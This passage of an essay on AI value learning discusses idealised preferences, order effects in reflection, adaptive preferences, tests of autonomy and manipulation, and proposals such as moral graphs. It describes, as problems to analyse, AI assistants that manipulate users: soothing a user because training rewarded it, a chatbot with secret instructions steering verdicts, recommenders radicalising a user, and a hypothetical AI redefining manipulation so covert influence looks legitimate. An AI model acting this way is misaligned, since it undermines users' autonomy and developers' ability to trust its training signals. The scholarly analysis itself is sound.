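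These objections are strongest against the requirement that Alice know what every life is like. She doesn't need to know what polar exploration is like to choose what to eat. She could try each diet for six months, and although the order might affect her judgement slightly, most people would trust that judgement more than a guess. A defender of full information could also imagine several informed Alices who each know a few lives and share what they have learned.

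Dividing the work brings back Pettigrew's problem of putting different selves' scores on a common scale. Informed preference therefore works reasonably well for choices that keep a person's life close to its present one, but much less well for choices that would turn her into someone else, where a value learner most needs help.

### Why should the ideal self have authority?

David Enoch raised a different difficulty in 2005. He asked why we should idealise Alice's preferences, rather than go by what she actually wants, if things are good for her because she wants them.

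Sobel sets out Enoch's argument, which compares a person's wants to the reading on a watch. We clean a watch and change its battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a better watch shows it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right and there would be nothing to repair. Improving Alice's judgement likewise makes sense if there is a truth about value for her to discover, but on the theories in question, her wants create the value. Enoch suspects that defenders of these theories require full information because it gives the answers they already think correct.

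One might reply that ordinary practice supports idealisation, since people do try to learn more before deciding what is worth having. Enoch answers that they usually think they are finding something out, which again assumes a truth that doesn't depend on them. He accepts that his objection does not refute one kind of theorist, who says openly that everyday thinking about value is confused and offers an improved replacement. Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis and Railton all presented their theories in roughly this spirit.

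Sobel also offers a justification for idealising that he thinks Enoch missed. He argues that information lets a person respond to the option itself. A careful ice-cream test has tasters clean their palates and changes the order of the flavours, in case toothpaste spoils the first one. These precautions help ensure that tasters are judging the ice cream, and they make sense even if no flavour is best independently of anyone's liking it. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to give familiar answers would be unlikely to choose an ideal self whose wants are so hard to know. Enoch maintained his objection in a reply titled *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

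Sobel's reply works for idealisation that gives a person more information about the options. It explains why Alice's wish for a burger should carry more weight once she knows how the salad tastes and what each meal would do to her heart. It offers much less support for making her calmer, kinder or more like the person she wishes she were, because those changes alter Alice herself rather than what she knows about the options. Most of the disputed parts of Yudkowsky's list are changes to the person rather than to their knowledge.

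### Choosing how to idealise

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that the facts do not settle these choices and that someone has to make them. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximise paperclips" written into its code. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and then check that the line was still there. People have no such line, and their desires, habits and principles are mixed together and often conflict. Idealisation is supposed to turn these into a set of values. If a person's true values are defined as whatever the procedure produces, nobody can check that the procedure left them unchanged.

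Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, without any false claims or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her ideal self have read it? She would call the change brainwashing now but insight after reading the novel. "Full information" seems to include the novel, but that makes her wonder whether she wants full information.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that compute something he can't explain to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether the enormous one has understood something precious or has come to hold values alien to his own.

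Carlsmith finds problems with several ways of choosing an idealisation procedure. A designer might look for one that is best for everybody, whatever they think of it. But a person who knows all the facts may still have to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition, and no further fact will settle that. The designer could use the procedure the person endorses now, but she may be torn about that too, or favour one that would lock in her present mistakes. Using the procedure she would endorse after idealisation is circular, and it rules out very little, because a thoroughly brainwashed person would endorse the brainwashing.

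Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" is circular in the same way. He answers that a good enough first procedure can design a better one, much as a programmer can use a crude tool to build a finer one. But a programmer can test the new tool on jobs whose results she can judge, and if the procedure defines the right answer, there is no separate result to test it against.

A more cautious approach is to idealise in small steps and let each version of the person approve the next. That would prevent sudden conversions but could still allow slow ones. If Alice would always accept any single change of up to 0.01 in the weight she gives to pleasure, and each step changes it by 0.005 in the same direction, a hundred approved steps move it by 0.5. The original Alice might well have refused the full change if someone had shown it to her.

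Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers and decide for themselves which ones to trust. This is good advice for Alice, but it is less useful to her assistant, which has to learn her values, because some of them may not exist until she decides on them.

### When the order of arguments decides

A small model shows how two careful reflections on the same arguments can end in different places. Suppose a person divides her concern between liberty and security, and gives liberty a weight of 0.5. Argument A persuades only people who give liberty 0.5 or more, and raises that weight by 0.2. Argument B persuades only people who give liberty 0.5 or less, and lowers that weight by 0.2. Each argument can move her only once.

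If she meets A first, she moves to 0.7, where B no longer persuades her. If she meets B first, she moves to 0.3, where A no longer persuades her. Both results are stable, and in both she has heard everything. This is path dependence, meaning where reflection ends depends on the order in which a person meets the considerations.

| Starting weight on liberty | Ends at, if A comes first | Ends at, if B comes first |
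|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The rows above and below the middle show another problem for a learner. The order makes no difference at 0.49 and 0.51, but the gap between them grows from 0.02 at the start to 0.42 at the end. A system that measured her present weight with an error of 0.01 could put her ideal self on the wrong side of most arguments about liberty.

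Even if an ideal self noticed that the order had determined her view and tried to correct for it, knowing that she might have ended at 0.3 wouldn't tell her what weight to adopt instead.

Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5. That is where she started, so her reflection has achieved nothing, and neither of her reflective selves holds that view. The average also depends on how one counts arguments. Suppose a second author publishes A in different words, and the new version persuades only people who have not already heard the old one. In a random order, one of the two versions of A now comes before B two times in three, and the average rises to

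2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.57

A value learner that averaged this way would let people change Alice's ideal values by publishing the same essay repeatedly.

Another reply is to act only where the paths agree, as Yudkowsky proposes when he says that the AI should leave options open. Let w be the weight on liberty. A policy that costs L units of liberty and gains S units of security is worth having if (1 − w) × S > w × L, or

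S / L > w / (1 − w)

The right-hand side is about 2.33 when w is 0.7, and about 0.43 when w is 0.3. Both selves therefore accept any policy that gains more than 2.33 units of security for each unit of liberty lost, and reject any that gains less than 0.43. Both would reject a night-time curfew that removed 10 units of liberty and added 2 of security.

They disagree about everything in between, such as street cameras with a loss of 4 and a gain of 4. Waiting for them to agree is often sensible, but it favours whichever self prefers the current situation. A system that waits would leave the cameras uninstalled, as the self at 0.7 wants, but if the cameras were already up, it would leave them there, as the self at 0.3 wants.

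It seems better to accept that the ideal preference is indeterminate within some range. Carlsmith leans this way, noting that plenty of useful words have vague edges and that none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. A range from 0.3 to 0.7 still excludes the curfew. It can't settle the question of the cameras, and the obvious candidate to settle that is the person herself.

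### What happens when people reflect

Researchers have tested whether ordinary reflection resembles the case of arguments A and B. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected both the philosophers' verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects persisted when the researchers encouraged philosophers to take their time and consider how they might have answered if the cases had been presented differently. Expertise and a little extra thought did not remove path dependence, although a few minutes with a questionnaire is far less than full reflection.

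Thinking harder can make judgements worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before giving their ratings. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who only rated the jams. In a second study, of 243 students choosing university courses, those who analysed the choice closely were less likely to pick the courses that better-informed people recommended.

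Wilson and Schooler favour an explanation that fits the research on constructed preferences. People can't always tell why they like a jam, so they write down reasons that are easy to put into words, such as its lumpiness, and then adjust their ratings to match. It is less clear that the students' judgements were worse, since a student who likes the jam that experts rank last isn't making a mistake. A 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues gives better evidence on this because it measured the students' own satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, and a few weeks later those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice than those who hadn't.

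The replication record is mixed, partly because later researchers mostly changed the task. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine reported in 1999 that basketball fans predicted tournament results less accurately when they analysed their reasons. John McMackin and Paul Slovic found in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements but better at estimating unfamiliar quantities. In a 2015 replication with 399 participants, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found little support for the stronger claim that people make better complex choices when distracted from thinking about them. So there is reasonable evidence that explaining a taste can distort it, but no evidence that people should avoid thinking about their choices.

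Deliberative polls give participants new information and opposing arguments, which the students in the jam study did not get. In this method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in moderated small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. America in One Room brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. The share of Republican participants who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%.

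Such a large change over one weekend doesn't show that the participants came closer to their ideal views. They learned facts, met people they would not otherwise have met, and knew that organisers were watching. A poll that measures only the total effect doesn't show how much each contributed, and it is not obvious which of them idealisation should include.

The effect also depends on the issue. In 2010, Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues reported a poll in New Haven in which half the participants discussed an airport expansion first and half discussed sharing tax revenue between towns first. Discussion changed views on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, much more than views on the airport, which people had been arguing about for years. Smith's convergence would require settled views to change as well.

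Christian List and colleagues (2013) looked for a weaker kind of agreement across several deliberative polls. They found that people who had deliberated were more likely to arrange the options along the same line, for example from least to most government spending, even when they preferred different points on it. The effect was strongest on less prominent issues. Sharing such a line makes a group's preferences easier to combine, because it helps to prevent cycles in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But people who share it may still disagree indefinitely about which option is best.

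People's views also depend on whom they discuss them with. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie arranged for about sixty people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Participants came from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and talked only with people from their own city. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and views within each group were more alike. The groups had no balanced briefings or expert panels, so the results don't refute Fishkin's method. But they do cast doubt on the idea that "grown up further together" describes a single process, because the outcome may depend on who is in the group.

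Together, the studies give more support to informing people than to having them reflect for longer. Sobel's ice-cream argument gives a philosophical reason for the same priority.

### An ideal that nobody can observe

An assistant that tries to learn Alice's idealised preferences can observe only the choices, ratings and comments of the actual Alice. It already needs some assumption about which of her choices are mistakes, and it now also needs to predict how she would respond to facts and arguments she has never encountered.

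Some of those predictions can be tested. The assistant could predict what Alice will want after reading her blood-test results, show her the results, and compare its prediction with what she then wants. If it does this often, it will learn how well it extrapolates over what Yudkowsky calls short distances. It can't test long extrapolations this way, because Alice will never become the idealised person they describe. Accuracy over short distances is also little evidence of accuracy over long ones, because errors can accumulate. If each step of an extrapolation has a 95% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, a chain of twenty has a 36% chance of containing no mistakes.

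Arbital does not recommend the proposal for a first attempt at a very powerful AI, partly because even terms like "know more" seem to carry value judgements. A system would first have to learn what people mean by such terms, from the same kind of feedback that made idealisation seem necessary.

The assistant could stop predicting and help the real Alice reflect, by finding evidence and raising objections. She would then have actually reached her conclusions. But the assistant would be choosing what she read, and in what order. Suppose she starts at 0.5 on liberty. If the assistant predicts that she will end at 0.7, it might show her argument A first because A seems more relevant, and she would end at 0.7. If it predicts 0.3, it might start with argument B, and she would end at 0.3. Either prediction would be a stable point in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because it helps produce the data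 that confirm it.

This can happen even if the assistant has no view of its own. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots took no side, and people's priorities still shifted for a while. The assistant also can't avoid the problem by predicting what people will think in a thousand years and acting on that today. As Arbital points out, the AI would affect their views over that time, and without the AI they might damage their own judgement in some other way.

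The assistant could show Alice the two arguments side by side, but she would still have to read one of them first. It could toss a coin to decide which, to keep its expectations out of the result. How much she valued liberty from then on would then depend on the coin.

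## When is a change of values legitimate?

If a coin toss can decide how much Alice ends up valuing liberty, there may be no single ideal Alice whose values would show which result is right. Most people would still trust a coin toss to choose which argument she hears first more than an assistant that always chose the one that would make her easier to please. So perhaps we should judge a change of values by how it came about. A change is legitimate if the way it happens leaves the new values with authority, much as a fair election can make someone mayor without showing that she is the best candidate. An assistant that could recognise such changes might be able to identify which of Alice's values to act on without determining which values her reflection should lead to.

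Philosophers have mostly studied this question as part of the theory of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as living by reasons and motives that are her own and not the product of manipulative or distorting forces. This description helps only if we can tell which forces are distorting. Some of the hardest cases involve a shortage of options rather than a manipulator.

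### Wanting what is within reach

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and that he never wanted them. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to restricted options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster meant an unconscious process in which the fox stops wanting the grapes because it is unpleasant to want what he can't have. A fox who admitted the grapes were too high and deliberately acquired a taste for lower fruit would not have an adaptive preference in this sense.

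The economist Amartya Sen showed why such adjustment matters to anyone who relies on what people report. In India in 1944, after the Bengal famine, only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition. If a clinic had divided 100 places between equal numbers of widows and widowers in proportion to their complaints, the widowers would have got 95 places and the widows 5. More answers from the same people would not have corrected this, because the widows were used to hunger and expected little.

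The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagrees with Elster about how to tell which changes of preference are suspect. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) sets out her argument. People often give up childhood dreams of becoming the world's best opera singer without noticing, and this usually does them good. Nussbaum therefore doesn't consider an unconscious adjustment suspect in itself, and judges the change by what the person ends up preferring. One of her cases is Vasanti, an Indian woman who regarded her husband's violence as painful but part of a woman's lot.

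Nussbaum also discusses videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to show other women their options. She argues that we think the videos improve women's preferences because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good. If the videos had taught women to accept beatings, nobody would call the result progress. She therefore starts from a list of central capabilities, the real opportunities that a flourishing life requires, such as health, nourishment and safety from violence. If someone has grown used to living without one of these, Nussbaum does not treat her contentment as evidence that it is unimportant.

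In a 2011 book, the philosopher Serene Khader defined adaptive preferences more narrowly, as preferences that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that they formed under bad conditions, and that they would probably revise under better ones. The last criterion is a prediction, which others can check by improving those conditions. Khader also denies that people with adaptive preferences must be irrational or lack autonomy. A widow who gives her food to her children may care more about them than about herself, or may be counting on them to look after her later.

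Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, criticises theories that make decent social conditions necessary for autonomy. Respect for autonomy is supposed to protect people from paternalism, and these theories remove that protection from the people in the worst conditions.

### Adjusting well to a disability

Calling a preference adaptive can also insult people who have adjusted reasonably, as the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). As Begon reports the objection, Nussbaum's list includes bodily health and the use of the senses, so a deaf woman who is happy with her life seems to prefer a life with something missing. Anyone who follows Nussbaum would then have to dismiss her testimony as a way of coping. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes calls her own position the "mere-difference" view, meaning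 that a disability makes a person different from most others but does not in itself make her worse off. Begon adds that Nussbaum's method looks circular, because people can help decide what belongs on the list only if they already value what is on it.

Begon tries to rescue the idea by separating two meanings of "adaptive". A preference can be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, as the fox's is, since he would be better off if he wanted the grapes and could reach them. A preference can also be a poor guide to what society owes people, as the widows' satisfaction with their health was, even if it made sense for them. When working out what society owes, Begon would set aside a preference for doing without some capability only if the person lacked that capability when they formed the preference. She would count the preference of a monk who gave up comforts he could have kept,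 but might not count that of a woman who never had any.

On this view, most deaf people's contentment does count. Someone who can learn, work and make friends in sign language has the capabilities on the list and exercises them differently. Her disability usually comes from a school or employer that makes no provision for signing. Begon treats severe chronic pain differently, because no social reform would remove it, but she insists that setting aside a sufferer's preference need not imply that he is irrational. However, in a later chapter, *Disability, rationality, and justice*, she describes all adaptive preferences as nonautonomous, which some people would also find insulting.

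The distinction between the two meanings is useful for an assistant because a person's sincere preference can determine how others should help her without determining what she is entitled to. A government should not spend less on the widows' health because they are content, but an assistant working for one of them should usually not override her wish to feed her children first.

### Endorsing the new value and its history

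Begon's test concerns opportunities, so it can't show whether a person with plenty of options has acquired a value that is really her own. Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to decide this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants to be free of it, while the other is glad to have it. Only the second acts on a desire that he wants to act on. We can apply the same test to changed values. Alice passes in June if she is glad to care more about pleasure, and fails if she wishes her old concern for her health would return. The test's main attraction is that it leaves her free to adopt any way of life.

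But someone can implant the approval along with the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this objection with a hypnotist who gives a person both. Frankfurt was willing to say that the origin of someone's desires makes no difference to whether she is responsible for acting on them. That may be right about praise and blame, but it doesn't help with value learning, because a system that scores well when Alice approves of it could earn her approval by changing both what she wants and what she wants to want.

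The philosopher John Christman therefore also considers how the person came to have the desire. In his 1991 account, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. In his 2009 account, it is her own if reflecting on how she came to have it would not make her feel alienated from it. Someone who found out about the hypnotist probably would feel alienated.

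Sharma and colleagues used something close to this test when they searched conversations with Claude for distorted value judgements. They told the model that rated the conversations to require explicit evidence that the user blamed the AI for the change, for example by saying it had talked her into a moral position. Regret about an action did not count, nor did a user crediting her therapist with changing her mind.

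Paul Benson objects that some influences are too deep for this kind of test to detect. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who has many friends and excels in her studies, but feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money trying to improve them. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so thoroughly that she probably would not have resisted the process even if she had watched it happen.

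The result also depends on who does the reflecting. Bob, the sceptic whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, may now be grateful for the change, although it would have appalled him beforehand. Christman requires people to be competent at reflection, which excludes someone still under hypnosis but not necessarily Bob, who may reflect carefully from premises he now believes.

### Openness and reasons

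Both of these tests rely on the judgement of the person who has changed. An alternative is to examine the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is influence that the victim is not, or could not easily become, aware of. On this account, a change of values would be legitimate only if the influence behind it was open.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that hiddenness is a poor test for manipulation because it includes harmless cases and misses some manipulative ones. Many decisions come from mental shortcuts that people don't notice, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. Some manipulation is also done openly. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies to attract buyers who know what he is doing. A company that makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription manipulates its customers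 even if they see through the tactic.

Klenk also objects on moral grounds to the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. If it does, then exposing manipulation ends it, and the burden of preventing it shifts to the victims, who must learn to spot it. The experiments with biased writing assistants add a practical worry, since people's attitudes shifted just as much when they had been warned.

Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells her she should be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. The message is visible, but many people would still call it manipulative. Appeals to emotion like this are one reason some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses rational thought. Klenk finds this definition both too broad and too narrow. It includes cases where people accept what a trustworthy witness tells them without deliberating,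 as they often do, though nobody has manipulated them, and it excludes peer pressure and charm that manipulate people without bypassing their reason.

Klenk prefers to ask why the influencer chose a method. He counts influence as manipulation when it aims at an effect and its method isn't explained by an aim of revealing reasons to the other person. This doesn't require bad intentions. A website owner might let software test different page designs and keep whichever sells most, without noticing that the winning design tricks people. The account also fits an assistant that soothes Alice because training rewarded soothing. Klenk suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons. An assistant with that aim might have mentioned Alice's blood pressure. He admits the account still needs work, partly because it risks classifying every generative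 AI system as manipulative.

Like any test based on responsiveness to reasons, it also needs a standard for what counts as a reason. The philosopher Susan Wolf showed the appeal of such a test in 1987 with the case of JoJo, who grows up admiring his father, a sadistic tyrant, and comes to share his values completely. JoJo might pass Frankfurt's test, and probably Christman's too. Wolf thinks he still isn't free, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong.

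But a test like Wolf's works only if someone can say what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many theorists want to separate governing oneself from governing oneself correctly, because otherwise people with mistaken values would seem to need someone else to decide for them. Benson's weaker test requires only that people can recognise and apply the standards relevant to what they are doing. That leaves open whose standards are relevant, and JoJo may be an expert in those of his father's court.

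Facts help us judge some cases. If Bob goes on believing his theory after seeing conclusive evidence against it, he is not responding to reasons, whatever his values are. Facts help less with Alice, because the pleasure of eating well and the prospect of a longer life are both good reasons. The assistant was trying to learn how much each should count. If the designers build in the answer, the assistant is applying their values instead of learning hers.

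### Learning to value something new

The philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) shows why it would be too strict to avoid these difficulties by asking Alice in advance and helping her change only in ways she had already endorsed. In one of Callard's examples, a student takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about a symphony, so she can't want to love it for the reasons a music lover would give. She also isn't just pursuing something she already values, such as a good grade, because she would think she had missed the point if the grade was all she got.

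Callard says that the student acts on proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a value that she hopes to understand better later. She can rationally work towards a value before she has it, though her present tastes count against the effort. Requiring her earlier self to approve every step could prevent her from learning. Unambiguous improvement has the same weakness, because it could let the bored beginner veto the lessons.

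Callard gives a reason to drop prior endorsement as a requirement, but the effort she describes is not enough to make a change legitimate. A recruit to a sect may also sense something profound that he doesn't yet understand and work hard to understand it. If he asks for an explanation, the leaders may tell him that he will understand in time, which a good music teacher might also say.

### Reshaping values and freezing them

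Ammann (2023) argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing legitimately. Her account concerns the process of change, so it can apply without judging whether the new value is good. She compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends several weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. For Ammann, the legitimacy of each change depends mainly on how far the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it.

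A third person, Finley, had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system showed them a stream of videos about it. Finley could have stopped watching, but the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

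The ability to turn back can't be a strict requirement. Nobody can try parenthood and then undo it, and a person who signs himself into a locked clinic gives up his power to leave because he expects to want to leave. We could call such changes legitimate if the person understood the commitment when he made it. That works better for the clinic than for parenthood, if Paul is right that nobody can know beforehand what being a parent is like.

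Ammann's concern about preventing change draws partly on John Stuart Mill. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds. An assistant that held Alice to the values she had in March could take that ability away even if it never tried to influence her. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot optimised for a user's present preferences. If the user approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

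Measuring values can also stop them from changing. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who calls this value collapse. What people value affects what they notice, and once they express a value as a number, they tend to notice only what the number measures. For example, students who concentrate on their grades may stop noticing their own curiosity.

Suppose Alice's assistant judges her dinners by salt and calories and reports both every evening. She may start to judge dinners by those numbers too, and forget how much she enjoyed cooking with friends, which the assistant never recorded. As she forgets, its simple model of her values will predict her choices more accurately. A developer who looked only at the predictions would think the assistant was learning her values, when in fact her values were changing to fit its model.

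### The tests applied to five cases

We can compare endorsement, acceptance of the history, openness and responsiveness to reasons by applying them to the same five cases. Bob's recommender turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he no longer responds to evidence. A student learns to love music in a class she chose to take. A woman loses her hearing, learns to sign, and after some years prefers her new life. A man who hates his craving for a drug enters a clinic under pressure from his family and takes medication that reduces the craving. A chatbot with secret instructions changes someone's verdict about a manager who promotes a relative, as in Teng and colleagues' experiment.

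| Case | Does the person want to have the new value? | Does she accept how it arose? | Was the influence open? | Did she respond to good reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist | Yes | Yes as a believer, no as a sceptic | No, he doesn't know why he sees the material | No |
| Music student | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if music is worth loving |
| Woman who became deaf | Yes | Probably, even if she regrets the loss | Yes, though she may have adjusted partly without noticing | Disputed |
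| Man leaving addiction | Yes | Probably, though he may resent the pressure | Yes | Yes in choosing treatment; the medication works without reasons |
| Chatbot user | Probably, while she thinks the verdict is her own | Unknown until she learns the history | No | Partly, but the chatbot would have argued either side |

Bob and the music student are both glad of their new values, so endorsement after the change can't distinguish their cases. Asking beforehand would have protected Bob, but it would probably also have ruled out the deaf woman's change, because few hearing people want to become content with deafness.

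The student's change is the only one that all four tests support, and the last test supports it only if music is worth loving. The tests of openness and reasons both count against Bob's conversion, which fits what most people would say about it. For the deaf woman, the result of the reasons test depends on how one already views deafness. Someone who thinks deafness is bad in itself will say that she has settled for less, while someone who agrees with Barnes will say that she has discovered how good a deaf life can be. Unlike most of the people judging her, she has at least been both hearing and deaf.

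The man's medication changes his desires without giving him any reason to change them, so the change would fail a strict version of the reasons test. It seems better to apply the test to his decision to be treated. But Elsa may also have had good reasons for going to her first cult meeting. The cases differ because he knew what the treatment was for and can review his decision when he leaves, whereas the cult tried to stop her from reconsidering.

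The chatbot chose its side only to oppose the user's first rating, and it would have argued for severity if she had started out lenient. Its reasons for leniency may have been good, but the manager's conduct had no effect on which side it took, so Klenk's account counts against the chatbot. The obvious remedy is to tell the user about the chatbot's instructions, show her the arguments for the other side and let her judge again.

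This may not fully undo the influence. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after the researchers explained that the feedback was false, it still affected how people rated their own ability.

Developers could ask people to label manipulative answers and train a model to recognise them, but Klenk doubts that wording alone is enough to identify manipulation. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. He also imagines an AI system that changes users' ideas about manipulation until they accept covert influence as legitimate persuasion. If developers then trained the next version on those users' labels, it would learn that covert influence was acceptable.

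When a change fails these tests, the old values don't automatically become authoritative again. JoJo has no better values to return to, and Bob has to live with the beliefs he has now. If months of the assistant's soothing made Alice relaxed about her diet, her request for a burger in June is weaker evidence of what she values, but she is still an adult who can choose her own dinner. The assistant could tell her what it had left out, stop soothing her, and order the burger if she still wanted it. Its developers would have a stronger case for excluding her recent ratings from the next round of training than for refusing her the food.

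## How can a system learn values that it also influences?

If developers discard the ratings Alice gave after an assistant had soothed her for months, they still need data to train the next assistant, which will influence her too. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this problem. A system could learn people's reasons as well as their choices, or treat a person as someone who is still finding out what she likes. Developers could also limit how much a system may change people, or stop rewarding it for steering them towards requests that are easy to satisfy. These proposals make different assumptions about values, and researchers have barely tested them on real users.

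### Learning reasons as well as choices

When Alice picks the salad over the burger, a reward model learns only that she preferred it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this leaves out her reasons. She may have been thinking of her health, or she may have followed a norm because everyone else at the table ordered salad. If people form preferences from values, norms and other reasons, a preference is evidence about them, and a system that learns only the preference will generalise badly to new situations.

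They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Alice first rates each option by separate standards, such as taste and health. She then works out, if she can, how much each standard counts in this situation, and finally she chooses. Suppose she gives the burger 9 for taste and 2 for health, and the salad 5 for taste and 8 for health. If the two standards count equally, the salad scores higher, with an average of 6.5 against the burger's 5.5.

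Two different changes would reverse that result. If Alice's doctor says that burgers are fine for her, she might raise the burger's health score to 6, and it would win by 7.5 to 6.5. Or she might keep her original scores and cut the weight on health from 0.5 to 0.3, and the burger would win by 6.9 to 5.9. The burger leads by one point either way, so a Bradley–Terry model would predict the same choices. But only the second is a change in what Alice values, and she could tell the assistant which change had happened.

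The model also allows for people who can't settle on a weighting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither country without thinking them equally good. A reward function must give each option a number, and a system that maximised it might push her towards one country before she had made up her mind.

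Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that choices alone contain enough information to recover people's standards. They suggest a more structured model of human decisions that includes language models, which have learned a lot about how people use words like "helpful". This is a research agenda, and they don't test it.

### Moral graphs

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a related method on a representative sample of 500 Americans. Moral graph elicitation has four steps:

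1. The researchers choose questions that someone might ask a chatbot. They used three divisive ones, including a question from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters when answering the question.
3. The interview produces a values card, which describes what the participant would pay attention to in choosing an answer. Purely practical considerations don't count. For someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, an intimate atmosphere could go on a card, but the opening hours could not.
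4. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge which one is wiser to follow in that situation. Each judgement links a card to a wiser one, and the links form the moral graph.

The interviews are meant to find the values behind people's slogans. Some participants at first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl not to have an abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they cared about whether she could consult trusted people with more life experience. Someone who disagrees with them about abortion might still agree that this is worth attending to.

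Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Cards from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's designers, one of whom worked at OpenAI for most of the project. OpenAI also funded the first run, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. The percentages measure what participants thought of the process, and people can find a process fair yet still receive a card that misdescribes them. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so the study can't show how such a model would behave or how it would affect its users.

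Participants also said they left with a better idea of what was important to them. The researchers count this in the method's favour, and they may be right. But we would also expect it if the chatbot had helped people form a view they didn't previously have. Asking for reasons gives the system more information, but the longer conversation also gives it more opportunity to influence the answer.

### Thick models of value

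*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents moral graphs as one example of "thick models of value". All three designers of moral graphs helped to write the paper, so its praise for the graphs is not independent. A plain ranking of options is thin because it omits why one option is better than another. A list of principles in ordinary language has more content, but the system must still guess what "be helpful" requires when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

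A thick model restricts what can count as a value without specifying which values people should have, much as grammar restricts how sentences are formed but not what they say. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to do this. A model can limit values to a certain subject or format, as the cards do. It can require that values be connected to real situations and practices, or that they serve some basic function, such as helping people live together. It can also require a new value to be a demonstrable improvement on an old one.

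The requirement of improvement applies most directly to people whose values change. One value might improve on another by correcting an error or filling a gap. If Alice moved from "eat whatever is healthiest" to "eat in a way I can enjoy with my friends for many years", the new value would fill a gap in the old one. A value can also improve on two conflicting ones by clarifying when each should give way. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to think in terms of respect for the person she is talking to.

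But people can describe almost any change this way. In June, Alice could say that her March values left out pleasure, though in March she would have said that her June values left out her health. Deciding which omission is worse means deciding how much health and pleasure each count, which is the question the assistant started with. A persuasive assistant could also supply the description that makes a change sound like growth.

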